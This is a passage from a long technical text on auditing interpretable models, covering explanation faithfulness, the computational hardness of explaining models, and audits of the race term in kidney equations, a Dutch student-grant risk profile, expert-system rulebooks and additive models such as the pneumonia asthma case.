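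SHAP values can also hide interactions. In the example, the average size of smoking's SHAP value across the four types of patient is 1, and it would still be 1 if the model were just x₁ + x₂. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures* (2022) makes the same point with the function x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄. SHAP importance ranks x₁ and x₃ equally, although x₁ acts alone and x₃ takes part in two interactions.

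LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model around it. It creates altered versions of the case, runs the original model on each one, gives more importance to those closer to the original case, and reports the weights of the best-fitting linear model. These weights depend on how quickly importance falls with distance. For the same smoker, LIME would give smoking a weight of 1 if it counted all four types of patient equally, and the weight would approach 2 if it gave almost no importance to patients who differ from him in more than one respect. Both weights are valid, so an auditor needs to know which setting was used.

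Faithfulness is how closely such an explanation matches what the model computes. One measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the output changes predicted from an additive explanation and the changes that occur when somebody alters the inputs. According to the smoker's SHAP values, hiding his smoking status should lower the prediction by 1.5, but the expected prediction falls from 3 to 1, an error of 0.5. Hiding his age gives the same error, and hiding both gives none. The infidelity over these three tests is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.17. A score like this covers only the alterations tested, so an explanation can score well and still miss a backdoor. A more demanding test uses a model whose exact importances are known.

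### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Computer scientists study how the time a computer needs to answer a question about a model grows with the model's size, which doesn't depend on whether the model is intuitive. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied four questions about models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

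For example, the 75-year-old patient from the fall study scored 14 on the original form (2 for age, 5 for a fall, 5 for drugs and 2 for needing help to move), one point above the high-risk cut-off of 13.

- **Minimum change required:** how few inputs would have to change to alter the output? For her the answer is one, since removing any of the four items takes her to 12 points or fewer.
- **Checking a sufficient reason:** do certain inputs settle the output, whatever the others are? Her fall and her drugs don't, because they add up to only 10 points.
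- **Minimum sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of inputs that settles the output? She needs all four.
- **Counting completions:** with some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"?

The table shows how hard each question is. The results for tree ensembles (models that combine the outputs of many trees, such as boosted trees) come from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), which also draws on earlier work.

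| Question | One decision tree | Linear model | Tree ensemble or multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

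"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes a problem manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are even harder.

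For a linear model, an algorithm can answer the first three questions by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the output and working down the list. In a tree, the minimum change is easy to find. For each leaf with the opposite answer, the algorithm counts the conditions that the patient fails to meet, then takes the smallest count. A minimum sufficient reason is harder to find because the chosen inputs have to block the path to every leaf with the opposite answer at once, and inputs that block one path efficiently may be a poor choice for the others. Multilayer networks can imitate any logical formula, so questions about them are at least as hard as the same questions about formulas.

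Barceló and colleagues therefore confirm the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks, except for counting completions, which has the same complexity classification for linear models and networks. Even there, a computer can closely approximate the count quickly for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. Trees and linear models can't be ranked against each other, because each is easier for one of the questions.

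Small whole-number weights also make an exact count easy. The fall score's original points add up to at most 49, so an algorithm can take the items one at a time and tally how many combinations reach each total. If all 18 items can vary freely, this takes about 900 updates, instead of listing all 262,144 combinations. People usually round a model's weights for the convenience of nurses and doctors, but rounding also helps automated checking.

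Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty of explaining an ensemble of trees depends more on the number of trees than on their size. A few trees remain manageable, but a large ensemble is hard to explain even if every tree in it is tiny. With linear models, an ensemble of just two is enough to make explanation hard. A hospital that combines two readable scores may therefore lose some of the benefits of their readability.

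*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends the analysis to additive models. If each input has only a few possible values, an algorithm can try them all to find each curve's highest and lowest contribution, then find a minimum sufficient reason in polynomial time. If the inputs are continuous, the problem stays easy for smooth curves but is coNP-hard for curves computed by neural networks. Exact SHAP values are also harder to compute for a yes-or-no category than for the underlying score, so an auditor who has the choice should explain the fall score's points instead of its "high risk" label.

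### What the hardness results assume

All these results concern the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees, but a tree that uses five inputs has only 32 sets of inputs to check. The results also don't measure human understanding. A linear model with 10,000 inputs is computationally easy to explain in this sense, but no person could take it in.

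NP-hardness is an obstacle only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If P equalled NP, all the decision problems in the table would have polynomial-time algorithms, and the gap between trees and networks would largely disappear. Barceló and colleagues also show that a 6-layer network is easier to explain than a 36-layer one, but only for networks with limited numerical precision and under a more specialised assumption about classes of logical circuits.

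Some researchers prefer bounds on actual running times, such as "no algorithm can do this in less than exponential time". Many of these bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. They lost that support in October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, as Aaronson (2026) reports. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that the algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it leaves P versus NP open and doesn't affect the classifications in the table.

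The new algorithm also will not make networks easy to explain soon. Ignoring constants, it divides the exponent by √log n, which is less than 4 even when n is a million. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, expects almost no one to be affected immediately, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

### Testing people

The most direct way to find out whether people understand a model is to test them. Molnar and colleagues cite several experiments that test simulatability, which is whether people can predict a model's output. That ability is a poor indicator of whether people notice when the model is wrong.

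*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs and others a model with eight, and some saw the model's weights while others saw only its inputs and prediction. The models all gave the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

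As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow the model more closely than the others. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were less able to notice and correct it. The researchers suspected information overload, since participants busy with the weights may pay less attention to the apartment.

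This result doesn't show that transparency hinders auditors, because the participants were members of the public recruited online, who saw one apartment at a time and were asked to estimate prices. An auditor who sees a large weight on bathrooms can check what price the model gives a small apartment with three of them. The experiments do show that how well people simulate a model can't be used to measure how well they find its faults. To measure fault-finding, researchers would have to plant flaws in some models, leave others clean, and record how many flaws reviewers find, how long they take and how often they raise false alarms.

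### Which measures help an auditor

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, would give all of these measures a minor role. Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. But Shen also accepts that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed and can help when people haven't fully specified what they want from a model. Audits often need both kinds of help, because an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have a complete specification and can't run the model on every possible patient.

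The computational measures are closest to an auditor's work because some of them address questions an auditor would ask. Suppose a hospital promises that a patient's sex never changes the risk category. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan et al.) calls this feature redundancy and proves that checking it is coNP-complete for additive models with discrete inputs. Still, an auditor who can see an additive model's weights can often confirm the promise quickly, because if the weight for sex is zero, no category can depend on it. If the weight isn't zero, the auditor has to check whether it can ever change the category. A one-point item in the fall score, for instance, can move a patient into the high-risk category only if the patient's other items add up to exactly 13. A large network has no single weight for sex that an auditor could check in this way.

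Decomposability helps an auditor check a model against its specification, because the auditor can compare each part with the document that describes it. The auditor can use interaction strength to judge how far to rely on one-input curves, and faithfulness to judge how far to rely on SHAP or LIME. None of these measures would reveal a rare backdoor. An auditor concerned about backdoors needs a guarantee that covers all inputs, such as a sufficient reason, or evidence that reviewers find planted backdoors in models of the same kind.

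The number of leaves or weights, the complexity of main effects and how well people can simulate a model mostly measure how easy the model is to read. This is useful, particularly to people who use a model every day. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) scores models on how interpretable their predictions are to clinicians, alongside fairness, privacy and three other qualities. A hospital could use such a score to choose a model, but a high score isn't evidence that an auditor would find the model's faults.

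Most of the measures also give the same result whether a person or a computer chose the weights. If a committee and a fitting algorithm produce the same 18 points, the two scores have the same interaction strength, and questions about them are equally hard to answer. Capacity and algorithmic transparency are the exceptions, because they describe how a model was produced. On the other measures, built-in structure makes a model easier to understand only if it simplifies the finished model's form.

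## Auditing hand-written rules and point scores

Hand-written rules and point scores are in one sense the easiest models to audit, because an auditor can work out any case by hand and find some errors without running the model. But a kidney-function equation and a Dutch profile for choosing which students to investigate were open to inspection for more than a decade before they were withdrawn because of their effects on particular groups.

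### Rewriting rules as a decision table

An audit of written rules has six steps:

1. Obtain the exact rules in use, including rounding, overrides like those on the fall-risk form, and any instructions that staff follow afterwards.
2. Rewrite them as a decision table, with a row for each combination of conditions and a column for the result.
3. Look for rows with no result and rows with contradictory results.
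4. Trace each weight and threshold to its source, as in the inventory.
5. Work out cases just above and just below each threshold.
6. Compare the results for different groups, using records of real people.

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, automated the table-building for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors at a Stanford cancer clinic. In their worked example, the rules set the dose of one drug from three yes-or-no conditions, which make eight rows: whether the patient's blood counts allow a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. The program found one row where two rules gave different doses, one where two rules gave the same dose, and two with no rule. The contradiction and both gaps concerned patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose,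 so a mistake could have done real harm.

Suwa and colleagues point out that a contradiction is the only irregularity certain to be a mistake. An empty row may describe an impossible patient, such as an alcoholic infant. Duplicate rules may do no harm in a program that stops at the first rule that applies, but a program that adds up evidence will count the same fact twice. While building ONCOCIN, the team used these checks and found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Researchers can also test learned models against a complete table, much as they have tested small neural networks against a written protocol.

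### The race term in the kidney equations

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring GFR takes an injection and a series of timed blood and urine samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood. The 2009 version of the standard equation, CKD-EPI, combined creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Researchers chose these terms, including race, and fitted the coefficients to patients' data.

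The race term in eGFR goes back to a 1999 equation, whose developers argued that Black people have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* rejects this as a misconception that lacked evidence.

In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls below 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the last step, which multiplied it by 1.159, ended up with 20.9 and so didn't yet qualify. At this threshold, the factor affected only Black patients whose initial result was between 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) and 20. An auditor can work this out from the equation alone, but needs measurements to find out whether 18 or 20.9 was closer to the patient's true GFR.

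*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) uses such measurements for 311 Black patients with a GFR between 15 and 45. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| Measured GFR | Error with the race factor | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| 30 to 35 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 40 to 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |
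| Whole range, 15 to 45 | +3.1 | −1.7 |

The equation did much better without the factor near the transplant threshold, but much better with it between 40 and 45. Some of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact. Measurements contain errors too, so patients with very low measured values tend to have somewhat higher true values, and patients with very high measured values tend to have somewhat lower ones. The study also reports a correlation with measured GFR of 0.61 with the factor and 0.75 without it. These can't be ordinary correlations, because multiplying every patient's estimate by the same number would leave an ordinary correlation unchanged.

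The effect on eligibility is clearer. Of 1,616 Black patients who started the study with an estimate of at least 20, 462 fell below 20 with the factor, and 589 would have done so without it. The median time to fall below 20 was 13.9 years with the factor and 12.0 years without it. The factor therefore delayed eligibility, but some of these patients might not have joined the list even if they had qualified earlier.

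Critics could challenge the race factor without access to anybody's software because it was printed in the equation. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that several US organisations began to reconsider the factor in 2019. Between September 2020 and June 2021, a task force compared 26 ways of estimating GFR and heard from patients and specialists. One objection was that clinics had no standard way of recording race, and another was that nobody knew how to apply the factor to multiracial patients.

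The replacement, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, uses only creatinine, age and sex. Its developers refitted the coefficients without race instead of deleting the race factor from the old equation. Deleting it would have cut every Black patient's estimate by 13.7% and left everyone else's unchanged, while refitting changed the estimates for both groups. Researchers can measure the size of the errors under each option, but someone still has to decide which errors are more acceptable.

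In June 2022 the US transplant network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for all new registrations, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* reports. That rule did not help Black patients already on the waiting list, who might have joined it late because of the old equation. From January 2023, a further rule required hospitals to correct those patients' waiting times.

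### The Dutch student-grant profile

The Dutch agency DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to help decide which of them to check for false claims. The profile involved no machine learning. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first of two reports that the organisation wrote for DUO, gives the formula:

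risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education. R₂ comes from a table of ages and distances and is highest for young students who live close to their parents. R₃ adds a maximum of 30 points for some students aged 21 or over, depending on how old they were when they left home and when they moved to their current address. A score of 60 or more counts as high risk.

For a 23-year-old who lives 3 km from the parental address, R₂ is 55. If R₃ is zero, the results are:

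| Type of education | R₁ | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1–2 | 1.2 | 66 | High |
| Vocational, levels 3–4 | 1.1 | 61 | High |
| Higher professional | 1.0 | 55 | Average |
| University | 0.8 | 44 | Average |

The type of education alone could therefore put a student in the high-risk group. A one-metre difference in distance from the parents' address could do the same. An 18-year-old in higher professional education scored 75 at 10,000 metres and 50 at 10,001.

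*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) includes the complete scoring tables, which contain several irregularities. The table for R₂ stops at age 50, but the one for R₃ continues to 65. The top risk category runs to 180, although no combination scores more than 144. The R₃ table also appears to contain a typing error. For students aged 25 or over who moved to their current address at 21 or 22, R₃ is 15 if they left home at 17 or 18, 0 if they left at 19 or 20, and 15 again if they left at 21 or 22. Students whose distance from their parents is unknown should be in the "unknown" category with a score of zero, but the formula gives them as much as 36 if R₃ applies. An auditor should ask what DUO's software did in these cases, because the irregularities don't prove that DUO treated anyone wrongly.

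The weights are harder to trace than those of the fall-risk score. Algorithm Audit found that officials chose the criteria in 2010 from experience and what they called common sense. DUO then derived the weights from data on 934 students, so even this profile was partly fitted to data. No surviving document explains how DUO selected those students or did the analysis. If officials picked the students by hand, groups they already suspected could have received higher weights.

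Algorithm Audit tested the criteria on random samples of 387 students from 2014 and 293 from 2017. Fewer than 4% of them, about 25 students, had misused the grant. Some distances from the parents were clearly related to misuse, but the evidence for age and education was too weak or inconsistent to justify using them. With so few cases of misuse, however, the samples could easily have missed a real effect. DUO's own checks in 2014 found misuse much more often, in 38.9% of cases. Algorithm Audit calls the process effective on this basis, but the figure doesn't show how much the profile contributed, because staff chose which students to visit.

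### Why the disparity took years to find

The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO that they might be biased. After a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO reviewed the profile itself and concluded that it did not discriminate directly. This was correct, since origin was not an input, but DUO seems not to have asked whether other inputs were proxies for origin. In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had defended in these cases had a migration background. Students who hire lawyers may not be typical, but the figure prompted an investigation.

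Even then, the auditors couldn't measure the disparity in their first report, because DUO had no data on students' origins. Statistics Netherlands supplied grouped data in May 2024, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to follow students through the process.

| Stage in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 22.0% |
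| Rated high-risk by the profile | 36.0% |
| Chosen by staff for a check | 63.2% |

The profile rated students with a non-European background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff chose them for checks 6.2 times as often. This is partly because 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was 42.1% among students living up to a kilometre from their parents and 11.1% among those living more than 50 km away. Age reduced the gap, because older students were more likely to have a non-European background and got fewer points. An auditor could not have learned these percentages from the rules.

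In 2019 the profile's ratio was only 0.9, but children of non-European migrants, who were born in the Netherlands, were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would have missed this, because DUO often didn't know where the parents of students born outside Europe lived, and the profile rated those students "unknown" instead of high-risk.

The profile's score was the easiest part of the process to audit, but staff added more to the disparity than the score did when they selected students manually, without a uniform protocol. They chose students with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as students of Dutch origin among those the profile had rated high-risk. Their instructions told them to look for students registered near their parents, so distance counted twice, much like the duplicate rules that Suwa and colleagues warned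 about. They also exempted student houses and could see each student's name. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials, but its study didn't cover how the disparity arose at this stage. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes a report that people already knew in 2010 that DUO's employees mainly selected vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch.

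It is unclear whether some of the disparity was justified. If students with a non-European background made up 22% of the 2014 random sample, it included about 85 of them and perhaps three cases of misuse, too few to compare rates. These students were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found no misuse. This is well below 6.2, so checks on them seem to have ended in a finding of misuse more often. Misuse may have been more common among them, or inspectors may have treated them more harshly, and Algorithm Audit could not tell which.

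Auditors without data on origin can use a clustering program to look for groups with unusually many high scores. Holstege and colleagues tried this on the 2014 students and found a group of 35,042, half of them rated high-risk. They estimated that 41% of this group had a non-European background, but still needed data from Statistics Netherlands to do so. The program adds little for a profile this small. Leaving R₃ aside, four types of education, five age groups and eight known distances make only 160 combinations, and anyone can read off which ones score highest.

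The government apologised in March 2024 and planned €61 million in compensation. In November the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated European data protection law, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) reports. DUO had given some students higher scores without proper justification and had never evaluated the algorithm, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). In June 2026 a state commission advised the government to stop this kind of data-driven profiling, as Cursor's *State Commission* reports.

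### When there are too many rules to read

DUO's scoring tables fit on a few pages, but the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s could have hundreds or thousands of rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections, could list the rules behind an answer. Suwa and colleagues describe a companion program, TEIRESIAS, that let an expert trace a wrong diagnosis to the rules responsible and correct them. This is very useful for checking one case, but the list contains only the rules that applied, so the expert has to notice if one is missing. MYCIN also combined weighted evidence from many rules, so overlapping rules could make its confidence in an answer too high even if each rule was reasonable by itself.

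Digital Equipment Corporation used a larger system, XCON, to configure the computers that customers ordered. It had about 750 rules when it went into service in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and the company was writing a successor in a new rule language. At that rate, about 60 rules changed each week, so if an auditor had taken three months to read them all, roughly 775 would have changed in the meantime.

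Software can do part of this work. A computer can easily make the roughly 19 million comparisons needed to check each of 6,200 rules against every other. But comparing rules two at a time can miss errors that arise when one rule's conclusion triggers another rule. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) addresses part of this problem with CHECK, a program that looks for gaps and charts how the rules depend on one another. Decision tables also grow quickly, since 20 yes-or-no conditions make more than a million rows. ONCOCIN's checker kept its tables small by grouping rules that set the same quantity in the same context. That works only if the rules divide neatly into groups, so a rulebook's auditability depends on how it is organised as well as how long it is.

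An auditor can find out what a small set of rules does by reading it. Under DUO's tables, an auditor can calculate the score of every possible student and, if the software follows the tables, rule out a hidden trigger. Judging whether the scores are justified or fair requires more than the rules. DUO's auditors needed random checks to test the criteria, and they needed data on students' origin to compare groups. They would have needed the same data if DUO had used a neural network.

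## Auditing additive models and small decision trees

An auditor could read all of DUO's risk profile because it consisted of a few small tables. Additive models and small decision trees can be almost as readable, even though a computer learns most of their contents. But nobody has written down what each curve in an additive model should look like, so the auditor has to compare the curves with what experts know about the subject.

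### How an additive model learns its curves

An additive model has the form

log-odds = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + a few pair terms

Each f is one input's shape function. A pair term is a grid with a value for each combination of two inputs, such as age and cancer, and software usually displays it as a heat map.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used method for learning such curves. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) describe the training steps in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. The program starts with a constant, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. It fits a tree with at most three leaves to the remaining errors, using only the first input, and adds 1% of the tree's output to the model. It then does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, and repeats the whole cycle for up to 5,000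 rounds. Because each tree uses only one input, the program can add up all the age trees to get a single age curve. This curve is exactly what the model computes for age, so the auditor needs no post hoc explanation.

The program then checks which pairs of inputs would best reduce the remaining errors, keeps as many as the user asks for, and trains their grids in the same way. Finally, it shifts every curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjusts the constant to keep the predictions the same. Otherwise one model could have many different sets of curves, because adding 1 to the age curve and subtracting 1 from the blood-pressure curve wouldn't change any prediction.

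*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an additive model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In its data, 10.86% of patients died, so the model's constant is about ln(0.1086 / 0.8914) = −2.1. The model's curves add 0.35 to the log-odds for a patient aged 86 and about 1 for a temperature above 41.5°C. If every other term is zero, the log-odds are −2.1 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.75, which is a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.75), or 32%. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, the age curve gives −0.27 and the risk is 20%.

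### Rule lists and sparse trees

In a rule list, only the first rule that matches a case counts. Take this invented list for pneumonia, in which BUN stands for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail:

1. If the temperature is above 40°C, predict high risk.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is under 50, predict low risk.
3. Otherwise, if BUN is above 30, predict high risk.
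4. Otherwise, predict low risk.

A patient of 45 with no fever and a BUN of 90 is classified as low risk because evaluation stops at line 2. Line 3 applies only to patients of 50 or over without a high fever. An auditor should therefore write out each line with all the conditions it inherits from the lines above, and count how many patients reach it.

Ordinary programs for training decision trees are greedy, meaning that they choose the split that helps most at that moment and never reconsider it. Programs for optimal sparse trees, such as GOSDT, look for the whole tree with the lowest score:

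score = share of cases the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of cases.

Suppose patients are at high risk if they take exactly one of two drugs that offset each other, and 25 of 100 patients fall into each of the four combinations. Neither drug alone predicts risk. If sex happens to match the risk in 60 of the 100 cases, a greedy program splits on sex first. With men and women in every combination, it must then split on both drugs for each sex to classify everyone correctly, which takes eight leaves and gives a score of 0.08. A tree that splits only on the drugs has four leaves and scores 0.04. Once the search has found this tree, it can discard every tree with five or more leaves without counting errors, because the leaves alone add at least 0.05 to the score. Bounds like this let the program prove, without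 trying every tree, that none scores better. CORELS, the program that found the arrest rules described earlier, searches for rule lists in a similar way.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* notes that GOSDT works on yes-or-no inputs, so a person or another program first has to choose cut-offs such as "over 50". These cut-offs belong in the auditor's inventory. The same benchmark, which covers 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets, found that methods designed to produce sparse models take significantly longer to train. Developers spend this extra time during training, and every later reader gets a smaller tree. GOSDT's tree is "optimal" only in its score on the training data, and a quite different tree may score almost as well.

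### The pneumonia case

Caruana and colleagues describe how a large US project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Its researchers trained several kinds of model to predict death, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, with 14,199 patients, their lead was only about 0.02. These patients came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, according to *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023).

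A less accurate rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The team asked the project's doctors about the rule, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

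The model was supposed to be used to decide who needed that care, so a hospital that followed it might have sent asthmatic patients home. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger. Those patients received the same treatment, so a model that gave asthmatics a low risk would have predicted their outcomes better.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed this by, for example, removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they kept the networks out of use because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but stored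 it in a single weight that anyone could change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models used 46 inputs per patient, including age and chest X-ray findings.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 |
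| Additive model with ten pair terms | 0.858 |

The additive model had learned the asthma pattern too. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers had not noticed in the earlier study. These two patterns are better evidence for the value of readable curves than the asthma pattern is, because the researchers already knew to look for asthma. They suspected that early or aggressive care explained the two new patterns, but left the question for further investigation.

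An auditor needs to know what the model is for to decide whether a curve like the one for asthma is wrong. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

### Reading and checking the curves

The auditor plots every curve over its full range, marks how many training cases fall in each part of the range, and adds a band showing how much the curve varies between refits. Caruana and colleagues drew their bands from 100 refits on resampled data. The auditor then looks for jumps, reversals of the expected direction, and odd treatment of missing values.

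The pneumonia model's age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. According to Caruana's slides, jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy, since round numbers have no biological significance. The predicted risk falls above age 100, but the error band is wide and there are few patients that old.

Missing values can produce stranger shapes. The heart-rate input is 0 for 91% of the patients, because nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so there is no data behind the curve across the normal range. If a hospital began recording every heart rate, the model would use that part of the curve for most patients.

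A program can help with this search by listing every one of the flat steps that make up an EBM's curves. It can also look for hidden triggers. A trigger that depends on one input must appear as a spike in that input's curve, and one that depends on two inputs must appear in a pair grid. The model cannot represent a trigger that works only when three inputs take particular values together. Checking the curves and grids therefore gives an auditor coverage that no number of ordinary test cases can.

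After marking suspicious features, the auditor asks an expert about them, checks the data, edits or refits the model, and tests it again. Hsiao and colleagues took all these steps with a model of lateral spreading, in which wet ground slides sideways during an earthquake. Their data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, 42% of which spread in the 2011 earthquake. The model's curve for groundwater depth lowers the predicted chance of spreading where groundwater is less than 0.7 metres down, which contradicts the physics. The training data contain only 21 such sites, and only two of them spread.

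Two or fewer out of 21 would happen by chance about once in 700 tries if the sites were independent. Neighbouring sites aren't independent, but the pattern may well be real. The researchers suspect it reflects soil type, which the model doesn't have as an input. They replaced the curve with one that only falls as the groundwater gets deeper. They also redrew the curves for shaking and distance to a river, and overwrote the parts of three pair grids that disagreed most with the new curves.

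Editing the model lowered its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.80 and raised false alarms from 6.9% to 12.2% of test sites, while missed cases fell only from 13.2% to 12.8%. The paper's abstract calls a 4–5% loss in accuracy acceptable, but the fall in AUROC is large. If soil type explains the quiet sites, the original model was getting them right for the wrong reason, and the edited model gets some of them wrong. Adding soil data and refitting the model would be a better fix. Without soil data, the edit makes sense mainly for places where the soil is likely to differ from Christchurch's.

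### What editing fixes and what it leaves

Doctors can make such edits without writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, delete it or force it to rise. The program shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy and which patients it affects, and keeps a history that auditors can read.

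The team used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. They raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000. The change affected only 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and caused the model to wrongly flag two who had survived. The team also smoothed a jump of 4.89 percentage points in predicted risk between ages 86 and 87, and set the effect of asthma to zero.

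A small loss of overall accuracy is weak evidence about whether an edit is right, because most edits affect few patients. A good edit may even lower the measured accuracy. Deleting the asthma effect makes predictions worse for the asthmatic patients in the data, because nearly all of them received intensive care. Zero is also the wrong value for the effect if asthma is dangerous without treatment, but the data include too few untreated patients to show how dangerous it is.

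Editing one curve also leaves related curves unchanged. Suppose early treatment lowers the log-odds by 0.6 for patients with both asthma and chronic lung disease, and the model has put −0.4 of this in the asthma curve and −0.2 in the lung-disease curve. Setting the asthma curve to zero still leaves these patients with −0.2 from the lung-disease curve. Deleting asthma as an input and refitting could be worse, because the lung-disease curve might then absorb most of the missing −0.4. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated input and retraining changes curves in this way. An auditor should therefore check the edited model's total prediction for asthmatic patients as well as the asthma curve, and look for pair terms that contain the edited input.

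Editing a model's curves can't repair a bad label either. Wang and colleagues describe a second model, for sepsis in children, whose curves a physician edited at length. For example, the physician flattened a dip at temperatures of 103 to 104°F that might have come from doctors waiting to see whether a fever drug worked. At one point the paper describes the curves as showing the risk of dying from sepsis, but the model's label is whether a child received treatment for sepsis. Like the fall-risk score based on precautions, this model learned to predict what staff did.

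### Language models as readers

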